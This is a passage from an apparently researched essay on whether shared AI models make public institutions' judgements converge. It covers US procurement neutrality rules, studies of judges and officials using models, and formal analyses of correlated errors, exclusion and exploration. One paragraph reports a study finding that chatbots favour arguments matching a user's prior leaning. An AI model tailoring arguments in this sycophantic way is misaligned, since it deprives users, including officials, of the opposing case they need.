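The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, went further in the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March. The draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma and omitted the exception for judgements that users request or can see. It let the government test products without disclosing the benchmarks. It also barred AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require vendors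 to retrain a model or change its weights. That provision would have removed many of the differences between companies' classifiers and system prompts but left their models' trained refusals in place.

After objections from industry, the agency published a milder version in June that keeps the neutrality requirement. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the new draft drops the reference to diversity and limits the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. Under the draft, the government must give a contractor written notice and a chance to correct a violation before charging it for the cost of removing a system, and must explain the basis for its finding. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) describes the text as a draft for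 comment, before any decision to adopt it.

The June draft would also bind companies that never signed a contract with the government. Its duties pass down the supply chain to the model's developer, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a contractors' association, considers this unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A contractor that cannot get such a developer to accept the terms may have to use another model, which would leave agencies with fewer options.

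### Hidden partisanship or a single buyer's standard

The rule can be read as protection against a company that slants its model without telling anyone, or as making one buyer's idea of neutrality the standard for every supplier. In comments on the June draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups took the second view. They warned that the government could use its own benchmarks to judge compliance with undefined principles, and so press developers to adjust their models to an administration's political aims (EPIC, 2026).

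The first reading is convincing where the facts are settled. Naloxone, for example, reverses opioid overdoses. If a company that disliked harm reduction instructed its model to cast doubt on this, an agency could cite the truth-seeking principle and demand a correction, and any pharmacologist could confirm that the agency was right. The government's definition of neutrality would hardly matter, because both sides could check the same evidence. But an administration that controls the tests and the payments might itself reject a settled finding. The Energy Department's clause creates a smaller problem, because saying that naloxone works disadvantages the viewpoint that it doesn't, though a sensible contracting officer would presumably accept the statement anyway.

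Whether the state should punish people for possessing drugs is a question of values, and here the rule can expose a deliberate slant. If a system prompt told the model to favour decriminalisation, disclosure would reveal it, and prompting the model to argue each side might show that one case was consistently weaker. This protects the analyst without anyone having to decide what a neutral briefing looks like.

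Policing unintended slant requires deciding what counts as neutral. Post-training can unintentionally make some policy options more prominent, as Peter and colleagues found with universal basic income, and the Energy Department's clause covers slanted default answers whatever the cause. A neutral briefing might give both sides equal space, follow the division of public opinion, weight the views of specialists or decline to discuss values at all, and each approach would produce a different briefing. Once the largest customer chose one approach and tested for it, every supplier would have a reason to train its model to follow it.

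A company could limit the effect by selling the government a separate version. That would do little to reduce monoculture in public institutions, because the agencies would still receive the standardised answers. The exception for requested perspectives helps more, but only if officials use it, since a plain question will get the default answer.

The concern about a single standard is therefore strongest for default answers on contested values. The evidence for it so far comes from the wording of contracts. Showing that suppliers' models have converged would require testing them before and after the rules took effect. The March draft shows how easily a buyer can write a particular political judgement into a definition of neutrality, though suppliers and critics can sometimes get such wording removed, as they did in the revision three months later.

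### Whether accuracy rules favour dominant views

A related criticism applies to truth-seeking, which seems the safer of the two principles. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that regulators, including the British, Belgian and Swedish data protection authorities, rely too heavily on accuracy to remedy AI's false statements. The paper points out that accuracy usually means agreement with a fixed set of reference answers. Developers rewarded for matching those answers have little reason to preserve a minority view that the answers leave out. The result may be what the paper calls a "consensus illusion", in which a model reports one perspective and the user wrongly concludes that everyone shares it.

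The argument is conceptual, and Li and colleagues do not measure how developers respond to accuracy rules. They also accept that accuracy is worth improving, and one of their examples shows why a public body would put it first. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. A benefits office that made a similar mistake about a deadline could cost a claimant money, and a wider range of perspectives would not help.

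The dominant view can also be inaccurate. Where models have converged on a popular misconception, as in the TruthfulQA results of Karouzos and colleagues, rewarding accuracy would push developers away from the popular answer.

The criticism has more force when a test permits only one answer to a question that researchers still dispute. Studies disagree about whether Oregon's law increased overdose deaths, partly because fentanyl was spreading through the state at about the same time. If the only accepted answer is "no", a model that describes the disagreement loses a point, and its developer has a reason to train it not to do so. The truth-seeking principle, by contrast, requires models to acknowledge contradictory evidence. Whether this requirement has any effect depends on the tests agencies use, especially whether they accept "the studies disagree, for these reasons" as a correct answer.

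## Whether officials take over a model's framing

Similar answers from models lead to similar official judgements only if officials act on them. Four steps lie between the two:

1. An official consults the model.
2. The official copies its wording.
3. The official accepts its framing.
4. The decision changes.

Consulting a model, copying its text, accepting its framing and acting on that framing are separate steps, and evidence for one doesn't prove the next. An official may ask a model about homelessness and ignore the reply. Another may paste in three paragraphs from the reply about housing costs, having already decided that they are the cause. A third may copy nothing and still come away thinking that addiction is a minor factor. Even an official who accepts the framing may be unable to act on it because a budget or a court ruling has settled the matter.

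### What officials ask models to do

The best evidence on real officials comes from a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts in Pakistan, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026). The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and adds the ten best-matching passages to each request before a language model answers it. They gave 1,197 judges the tool and training in how to use it. Another 180 got the tool with a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

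Access alone led to little use. Judges with the specific training sent about 212 more requests than the control group, while those with the general course sent about 25 more. Counts of software licences, like the Australian ones, are therefore a poor guide to how often officials consult a model.

In nearly 60 percent of their requests, the judges asked the model to explain law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning. Requests for substantive work are the most obvious cause for concern, but requests for explanations may matter as much, because a judge who asks what a legal test requires could adopt the model's interpretation without copying any of its text.

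### AI text in official documents

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for copied wording in about 3,000 documents from ten official American and Chinese sources, using Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Scores were near zero in 2021. By 2026, the average share of AI text in a document was 5 percent for the American sources and 7 percent for the Chinese ones, with wide margins of error. Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing.

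The American text appeared mostly in publications at some distance from policymaking. The highest scores were 10 percent for *Military Review*, an army journal, and 8 percent for news from the defence research agency DARPA. There was no sign of it in Federal Register documents that mention AI or in releases from the White House science office, though the 2026 sample included only five of those releases. In China, the internet regulator scored 13 percent and the science ministry 11 percent. The comparison between countries is shaky because Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese. Pangram also helped to fund the study.

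A broader measurement also gives a low figure for government. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 5.8 percent of pages on .gov sites contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 29.5 percent on .com sites. The low .gov figure fits poorly with Aberman's claim in Federal News Network that sameness is already visible across agencies, though he was writing about memos and briefings, most of which never appear online.

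AI text has also become more common in parliaments. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied British ministers' written statements and Swedish members' motions up to April 2026. They trained a classifier on texts from before ChatGPT and on versions of those texts that Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote from summaries. It detected a steady increase in AI text from 2022 in both parliaments. Few politicians disclose their use of AI, although the Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version. The study left out transcribed speeches, so it doesn't show whether members also read AI text aloud in debates. People who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary, which could account for part of the increase.

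In the Pakistani trial, the tool and specific training raised the share of AI text in judges' opinions by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, from 15.2 percent in the control group. The estimate covers only 191 judges, and random assignment was a weak predictor of which of them used the tool. A test designed for that problem could not rule out zero effect (*p* = 0.16). Officials also have other ways to reach a model. The control judges had no access to JudgeGPT, but their opinions still contained AI text, and 55 percent of those who answered a survey called themselves frequent users of generative AI.

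None of this shows whose framing a document contains. Pangram can't reliably distinguish a memo that a model drafted from one whose grammar a model corrected, or identify which company's model was used.

An experiment with the public suggests that people often leave AI text unchanged even when it gives reasons they didn't supply. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about political propositions on topics such as immigration and healthcare. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then received one of these three inputs and wrote a paragraph, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 percent of the paragraphs, and most of those edits were slight. The rate stayed below 30 percent even when the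 model had received only the rating and had to generate all the reasons. Participants had little at stake, and an official who must defend a memo would presumably read it more carefully.

### Experiments with slanted assistants

Research on whether writing with AI also changes opinions goes back to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). Researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, set to favour one side, that suggested how to continue as they typed. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it as people who wrote without help. They were also significantly more likely to report that opinion afterwards.

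*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up, describes two experiments with 2,582 people on topics including the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants with the slanted assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings about bias didn't prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-written arguments.

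The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Their essays contained no AI text for a detector like Pangram to find. Low scores for Federal Register documents are therefore weak evidence that models have not influenced the officials who wrote them.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced some of the work of forming ideas. Writers felt in full control because they could edit the text, and they did not notice the assistant's influence. If officials work the same way, requiring a person to approve every AI draft offers less protection than it appears to.

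These are good experiments, but their conditions were quite different from those in a ministry. The researchers slanted the assistants on purpose, and the participants wrote short pieces with no colleagues to question them. The experiments also measured participants' opinions rather than how they framed the issue. One suggested sentence opposed the death penalty on the grounds that it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This treats the death penalty as a constitutional issue and leaves out deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions. A participant could adopt that framing and still support the death penalty, so a five-point opinion scale would not detect the assistant's influence.

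Commercial models may also push different users in different directions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. A minister's adviser and an opposition researcher could therefore get different arguments from the same model. This would preserve their disagreement, though for a bad reason, since each would hear less of the other side. Officials who started with the same view, or with none, could still receive the same framing.

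### Whether decisions change

When an AI disagrees with people, they sometimes change their answers but usually keep them. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They switched on 32.7 percent of the trials where it disagreed and on 0.3 percent of those where it agreed. Because participants always answered first, the experiment doesn't show what happens when an official consults a model before forming a view. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

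The Pakistani trial offers some reassurance about real decisions. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with more trained users resolved more cases, about 6.3 percent more at the median level of exposure. Appeals per resolved case did not rise, and an AI-based check of the opinions found no shift in gender or religious bias. High Court reversals, which would be a better test of quality, may take several years to appear.

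But courts can resolve cases faster without more appeals and still reason more alike. The trial's main results count the statutes and precedents each opinion cites, but don't compare whether judges with JudgeGPT cite the same ones. For judges with the specific training, the estimate was 2.9 fewer citations per opinion, against a control average of 7.4. The ordinary test can't distinguish this from zero, but the test designed for weak assignment suggests that the tool had an effect in at least one of the two groups that received it (*p* = 0.037). Even if the drop is real, it could mean that judges used a narrower range of sources or that they left out unnecessary citations.

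Spiro, whose comparison of models' forecasting errors showed how alike they were, also looked for signs that people had absorbed those errors. The first of these studies used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It compared the community's last forecast before that November with its first after 1 February 2023, and fitted

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

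Here β₁ measures movement towards the truth, and β₂ measures any further movement towards the models. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023 (*p* = 0.36). If the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's, the community moved about 0.2 points towards it.

This is a weak null result, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a true effect as large as the one it estimated. The 95 percent interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, and its upper end exceeds the β₁ estimate of 0.061. So the data don't rule out a pull towards the models about as strong as the pull towards the truth.

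The study's timing is also a problem. None of the three models whose forecasts Spiro used existed in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about two months. The study could have detected only very early influence, and only from models that shared the later models' errors.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to influence. They are experienced, and they learn how their forecasts turned out, while policy officials seldom get such clear feedback. The community's average squared error was about half that of the best model. The community forecast is a weighted median, so it might not move if only a minority of forecasters copied a model.

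Spiro's other study of human forecasters compared errors by subject. The models overestimated the chance of a yes much more for technology than for geopolitics, for example. Before ChatGPT, the community's errors followed a similar pattern (correlation 0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if forecasters were absorbing the models' biases. But the comparison covers only five subjects, one of which had just six later questions, and the change could easily be chance (*p* = 0.92). Spiro takes the earlier resemblance as a sign that the models learned their biases from people. If that is right, an official who consults a model may get back a common human mistake that looks like an independent second opinion.

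### Coding competitions and what people delegate

The strongest evidence that people can share tools without sharing ideas comes from programming. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 public entries to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. One small convention that spread was the choice of seed, an arbitrary number that programmers often set so that others can reproduce a program's random steps. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the entries that set a seed used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams' novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The number was already popular before ChatGPT, but its share grew much faster afterward.

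Burtch measured how similar entries to the same competition were, using both the literal code and an embedding model meant to capture what the code does. After ChatGPT's release, the literal code grew more alike, including variable names and routines for loading data. Similarity in approach, such as the choice of machine-learning methods, did not change significantly. The pattern held among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of newcomers does not explain it.

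The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is limited. Competitions with more AI-written code comments also had slightly more similar approaches, though this association was about half as large as the one with similarity in the code itself. The competitors had a strong reason to differ, since they were trying to beat one another.

Burtch's explanation may apply more widely than the result. Kaggle competitors tend to specify the method themselves and leave the seed to the assistant, so only the choices they delegate converge. On this account, an official who tells a model to draft the case for more social housing keeps control of the framing, while one who asks for a briefing on homelessness delegates it. Civil servants work under deadlines and are rarely rewarded for an original diagnosis, so they may delegate more of the substance than the competitors do. The judges' requests included both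 kinds, since some judges had already settled the conclusion and others asked the model to supply it.

### One omission at four stages

An invented example shows how a framing might pass between institutions. An agency wants more households to receive a winter heating grant, and its officials ask a model for a draft. The draft gives long forms as the reason for low take-up and proposes paying the grant automatically to whoever holds the energy account at each eligible address. It leaves out tenants whose rent includes heating, so the money would go to their landlords, who hold the accounts.

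An official who has worked on the grant's telephone line might notice. A statute might also require the agency to assess the effect on poorer tenants, but this would help less if the same model wrote the assessment.

The agency then consults the public, and 60 of the 5,000 responses describe the problem. A model sorts the responses by the consultation paper's themes (forms, payment dates and fraud) and puts those 60 under "other". A tenants' union could still ask to meet officials and point out the omission. In the United States, agencies must respond to significant comments, and a court can set aside a rule if they don't. That protection depends on someone recognising the comments as significant, or being able to afford a lawsuit.

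In the legislature, a researcher gives a model the proposal and the summary of responses, and gets a briefing about forms. An opposition member has a reason to look for people who would lose out, and might call the tenants' union as a witness. Even the same model might well mention tenants if the opposition's staff asked it who might miss out under the scheme, because models can often produce alternatives missing from their first answer.

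Two years later, auditors ask a model how to measure the grant's success. It suggests the share of eligible addresses that received a payment, which is 96 percent. That figure includes the payments that went to landlords. If the statute says the grant is meant to help households pay for heating, the auditors have grounds to ask whether the households got the money. Interviews with a sample of tenants would show that some did not.

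The omission can spread in two ways. The model may leave out the same tenants each time someone asks it a similar question. Each body may also carry over the omission from the previous body's document, which would happen even without AI. Using a different company's model at the audit office might prevent the first, but it would do little about the second if the auditors gave that model only the agency's papers.

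### The missing study

No known study has measured framing across public institutions that share a model. Atkinson and O'Bryan measured AI text without examining its content, and the Pakistani trial covered one institution. Peter and colleagues counted topics in models' answers, but nobody seems to have applied a similar method to documents from several public bodies.

A suitable experiment would recruit staff from agencies, legislative research offices and audit offices, and give them realistic proposals with a file of original evidence. The researchers would randomly assign each proposal to one of three arrangements: no office uses a model, all use the same model, or each uses a different company's model. People who didn't know the arrangement would list the causes, remedies, affected groups and sources in each document.

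Overlap between two documents could be measured as the share of their combined items that appears in both. Suppose the average overlap were 0.30 when officials use no model, 0.40 when they use different models and 0.55 when they use the same one. Using any model would then add 0.10, and sharing one would add another 0.15. A government could remove only that 0.15 by spreading its offices across suppliers.

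The experiment should also track the four steps separately. Researchers could use usage logs to identify which officials consulted the model, matching phrases to identify what they copied, and the lists of causes and remedies to identify whose framing they accepted. To measure decisions, they could ask each office to recommend adopting, changing or rejecting the proposal. The file should include evidence about a group that models tend to overlook, such as the tenants, so that the researchers can count how many offices missed it. Giving some offices the original evidence and others only the previous office's document would separate the two routes.

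Such a trial would need many proposals, probably dozens, because offices that work on the same proposal aren't independent observations. Researchers could start with an easier study, using the Pakistani opinions to check whether judges with JudgeGPT cite the same precedents in similar cases more often than judges without it. This would test for convergence only within the courts.

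## Whether sameness across institutions does harm

Even if officials adopt a model's framing, the resulting sameness could be harmless, or an improvement on what they did before. Critics expect four kinds of harm. Institutions might catch fewer of one another's mistakes, shut out the same people, and try fewer approaches, and public debate might lose some of the disagreement that democratic checks depend on. Most of the formal research on these harms concerns hiring, and its results only partly apply to government.

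### Fewer corrected mistakes

The argument about errors has three premises: separate institutions make partly different mistakes, one institution's correct judgement can override another's wrong one, and a shared model removes the differences. The first two make up the familiar case for second opinions, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose three reviewers each judge proposals correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

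0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If all three instead repeat the judgement of one model with the same accuracy, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

Most real groups fall between these extremes. To find out how many independent sources a group is worth, suppose that each of *n* estimates has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides by *n*²:

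variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to three reviewers. Its last two columns show the results if all three copy one judgement in a share ρ of cases and judge independently in the rest.

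| Correlation ρ | Three sources count as | Majority is right | All three miss a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 87.7% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 84.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 82.2% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 20% |

Spiro reported an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, but this figure is probably too high because of how Spiro calculated it.

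Adding sources of the same kind helps less and less, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling for online shops, used 21 AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed each of its members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

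Each institution in a government often has a chance to stop a bad proposal, and the institutions seldom take a majority vote. When each can stop it, the proposal survives only if they all miss the flaw, so the last column of the table is more relevant than the majority figures. In that column, the share of flawed proposals that get through rises from 0.8 percent with independent reviewers to 20 percent with one shared judgement, a much larger change than in the majority figures.

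However, independent vetoes block more sound proposals. If each reviewer also wrongly objects to 20 percent of sound proposals, only 51 percent pass all three reviews, compared with 80 percent under a shared judgement. Legislatures and courts can reduce this loss by sending a proposal back for correction, but a government that values speed could reasonably prefer fewer separate reviews.

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic defence of such duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). It begins with an airliner that had a rudder problem but landed safely because the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau credits such redundancy with making airliners reliable and adaptable, and he thought the same held for public administration. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height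 of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation reduced to the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error.

The rudder story also shows that a spare part has to be different from the original. A second rudder with the same fault would not have helped the pilot. Similarly, an audit office that relies on the ministry's model adds the expense of a second review without much of the protection. Duplication can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Reviewers may all check less carefully if each expects the others to find the mistakes.

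One reply is that human reviewers were never independent. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, accept that shared news sources have always correlated people's judgements, but think AI is worse because people use it for more of the day and in private, where no competitor can publicly correct what it tells them. The point about privacy applies only partly to government. An official's exchange with a model is private, but rules, judgments and audit reports are usually public, and anyone can challenge them.

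A better reply is that a shared model may be more accurate than separate reviewers. A model that is right 90 percent of the time slightly outperforms the majority vote of three independent reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time. But if any one reviewer can veto a proposal, the shared model does much worse, letting through 10 percent of flawed proposals, compared with 0.8 percent for the three reviewers.

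### When a more accurate tool makes the total worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves, with a simple model of hiring, that greater accuracy does not guarantee a better result even where nobody has a veto. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor, who gives every customer the same one. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate in its ranking.

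The result depends on two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate private lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better, on average, than the second name on that list. After one firm has hired, a fresh list is therefore more useful than the next name on the old one. The second condition is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival used a less accurate list, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person.

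The proof starts with a shared list that is no more accurate than the private ones. The first condition implies that a firm whose rival uses the shared list would rather use its own. As the shared list becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. At that point, the second condition implies that the firm would do better if its rival returned to a private list, because the rival would leave better candidates behind. The same holds for the rival, so both firms would gain by giving up the shared list together, but neither would gain by doing so alone. If the shared list is slightly more accurate still, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, so both use it, even though both would do better with private lists.

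The loss from sharing a list can be tiny, as an invented example shows. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's private list ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and a shared list does so 60 percent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, the two hires have an expected total value of 2.483 with private lists and 2.472 with the shared one. Neither firm would gain by returning to its own list alone, because it would then expect 1.229 instead of 1.236.

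The gap can be much larger when there are many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market in which firms can only estimate each applicant's true value. In a monoculture, all firms see the same estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. In a polyculture, each firm's estimate has an independent error. Applicants have random preferences among firms and take the best offer they get. Firms fill a fixed number of jobs, which results in every firm using the same cutoff score.

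An applicant in the monoculture gets a job if the single estimate is above the cutoff. In the polyculture, only one firm's estimate has to be above the cutoff, so the applicant's highest estimate decides. With many firms, strong applicants almost always have a higher best estimate than weak ones. The polyculture therefore hires almost only the best applicants, even if each firm's estimates are poor. This result holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan note that later work by Peng and Garg found that the polyculture does no better than picking at random when large errors are common enough.

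Monoculture has advantages for applicants in this model. Everyone who gets a job gets it at their first-choice firm, because an applicant above the shared cutoff receives offers from every firm. Monoculture also reduces the advantage of being able to send many applications.

### Market incentives and ensembles

Raghavan co-wrote the original warning about monoculture and later, with Hedden, co-wrote the fullest defence of monoculture. They accept that independent judgements can add information, but doubt that the benefit will be large in practice, because correlated errors reduce it whether the decision-makers are people or algorithms. Firms also don't have to use the shared tool. If every competitor relies on the same narrow information, a firm can profit by finding good candidates the others missed.

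Hedden and Raghavan cite a generalisation of work by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that firms choosing their own tools achieve at least half of the best possible total value. Losing half would be serious, but they say the gap is much smaller outside unusual cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

Hedden and Raghavan's most ambitious claim is that one tool can match or beat many separate ones. They simulated 1,000 candidates, with values drawn from a bell curve and scoring errors that had half the spread of those values. They compared one ordinary score shared by all firms, a separate score for each firm, and an ensemble, which is a single tool that combines others, here by giving every firm the average of the separate scores. The ensemble did best for every number of firms tested. Separate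 scores came close behind, and the ordinary shared score was further back. The order was the same whether firms hired one after another or all at once.

The ensemble does better because every decision uses all the information, whereas firms with separate scores each know only their own. But the simulation assumes the scores start with independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible. They also admit that building an ensemble may mean repeating all the work that separate decision-makers would have done, including asking every hiring manager for an opinion.

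The market argument is weak for public bodies. A firm makes money by finding overlooked talent, but a ministry that finds an overlooked cause of homelessness has no competitors to win business from. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make models more varied for scientific research, but less so for government communications and legal work, where users prefer consistent, low-risk language. Opposition parties, journalists and lawyers do have reasons to look for what the government missed, so they may partly replace competition, provided they don't rely only on the same model.

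Kleinberg and Raghavan's result does not carry over to most policy analysis either. It depends on a candidate hired by one firm being unavailable to the other, whereas two agencies can adopt the same policy. The model fits research councils choosing among applicants better than it fits ministries writing housing policy.

The ensemble claim applies more widely, but a lot depends on how the ensemble combines its parts. If every institution used the majority judgement of the three reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time, 10.4 percent of flawed proposals would get through. That is about half as many as with one reviewer's judgement, but still 13 times as many as with three separate vetoes. An ensemble that approved a proposal only when all three reviewers approved would match the separate institutions exactly, at least in theory.

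### The same people refused everywhere

Exclusion becomes a problem when a person depends on several decision-makers and a shared tool makes them all refuse. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic failure. It can be much worse than an ordinary mistake, because someone whom every employer rejects may be unable to support a family. They add that some people deserve to be refused everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author, argues elsewhere that people whom a shared tool shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people.

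Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share a ranking. The firm that chooses second can't hire the person the first has already taken, so someone rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. Monoculture does not increase the number of people who miss out, but it changes who they are. Peng and Garg find that it more often leaves out people whom fully informed firms would have hired.

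Hedden and Raghavan also respond to some versions of the objection that concern individuals' chances and social groups. With two firms, three candidates and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without a job, whether the firms share one ranking or use two separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan describe some cases in which monoculture is more likely to exclude an entire social group and others in which polyculture is, and they see no clear reason to think either kind is more realistic. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when all the decisions come from one ranking.

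Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge an exception. If firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs with several independent algorithms than with one. They set this case aside because it implies that polyculture creates jobs, which is implausible in a labour market. Many public benefits, however, normally go to everyone who qualifies. Someone who meets the conditions for a disability payment is entitled to it, and approving one claimant does not take the payment away from another.

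Suppose some people are each entitled to three benefits from three different offices, and each office wrongly refuses 10 percent of eligible claimants. If the offices make mistakes independently, 0.1 percent of these people lose all three benefits. If one model's reading of their circumstances decides every claim, 10 percent lose all three. The average number of wrongful refusals is 0.3 per person in both cases, and fewer people lose any benefit under the shared model (10 percent, compared with 27 percent). So the objection to sameness holds only if losing three benefits is more than three times as bad as losing one, which is quite plausible for someone with no other income.

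The harm from sameness is clearer in appeals. If an office wrongly refuses 10 percent of eligible claimants, they all appeal, and an independent tribunal misses a fifth of the errors, 2 percent of eligible claimants remain wrongly refused. If the tribunal instead adopts the interpretation of the rule that the office took from its model, the figure stays at 10 percent.

Some programmes don't use a threshold. Social housing and research grants usually have a limited number of places or a limited budget, so the fixed-jobs reply applies to them reasonably well. Hedden and Raghavan extend the reply to lending and university admissions but leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

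Random variation between offices would be a poor remedy for wrongful refusals. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have claims of different strength to something scarce, fairness requires a weighted lottery among them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this. Even if Broome is right about jobs, his argument has little bearing on a benefit that the law promises to everyone who qualifies. Offices that apply the same rule should treat the same circumstances alike, and a shared tool may help them do so, but the tribunal that reviews their decisions should not use that tool.

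### Fewer approaches tried

A shared tool may also keep recommending what has worked so far, so nobody finds out whether something else would work better. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They study it with a "bandit" problem, in which people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates and learn only about the option they choose. Everyone picks whichever option has done better so far. If the better option does badly at first by chance, people may stop choosing it permanently.

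In the monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. In the polyculture, separate groups see only their own members' results, apart from a small sample that everyone sees at the start. In simulations of 1,000 choices, society's collected records pointed to the wrong option less often when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that polyculture does better on this measure if the process goes on long enough.

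Hedden and Raghavan ran a second simulation for hiring, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds. Firms have to explore somewhat here, because they can't all hire the same person. Firms with separate information (a polyculture) still hired better than firms in an ordinary monoculture. But an ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information led to much better hiring than either, and left society about as well informed as the polyculture did. They add that large online platforms already test options they think are inferior, and that a few users who ignore the recommendations may provide enough exploration for everyone.

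State governments can explore in much the same way. Oregon's decriminalisation of drug possession gave other states evidence about a policy they had not tried. If every state's officials had followed one model's recommendation in 2021, either all states would have tried decriminalisation or none would have, leaving no other state for comparison. Unlike the groups in the bandit model, which have to keep their results secret, states can try different policies and publish what happens. Governments can also run pilot schemes, though someone has to propose the unfamiliar option first, and a failed experiment harms the people who live under it.

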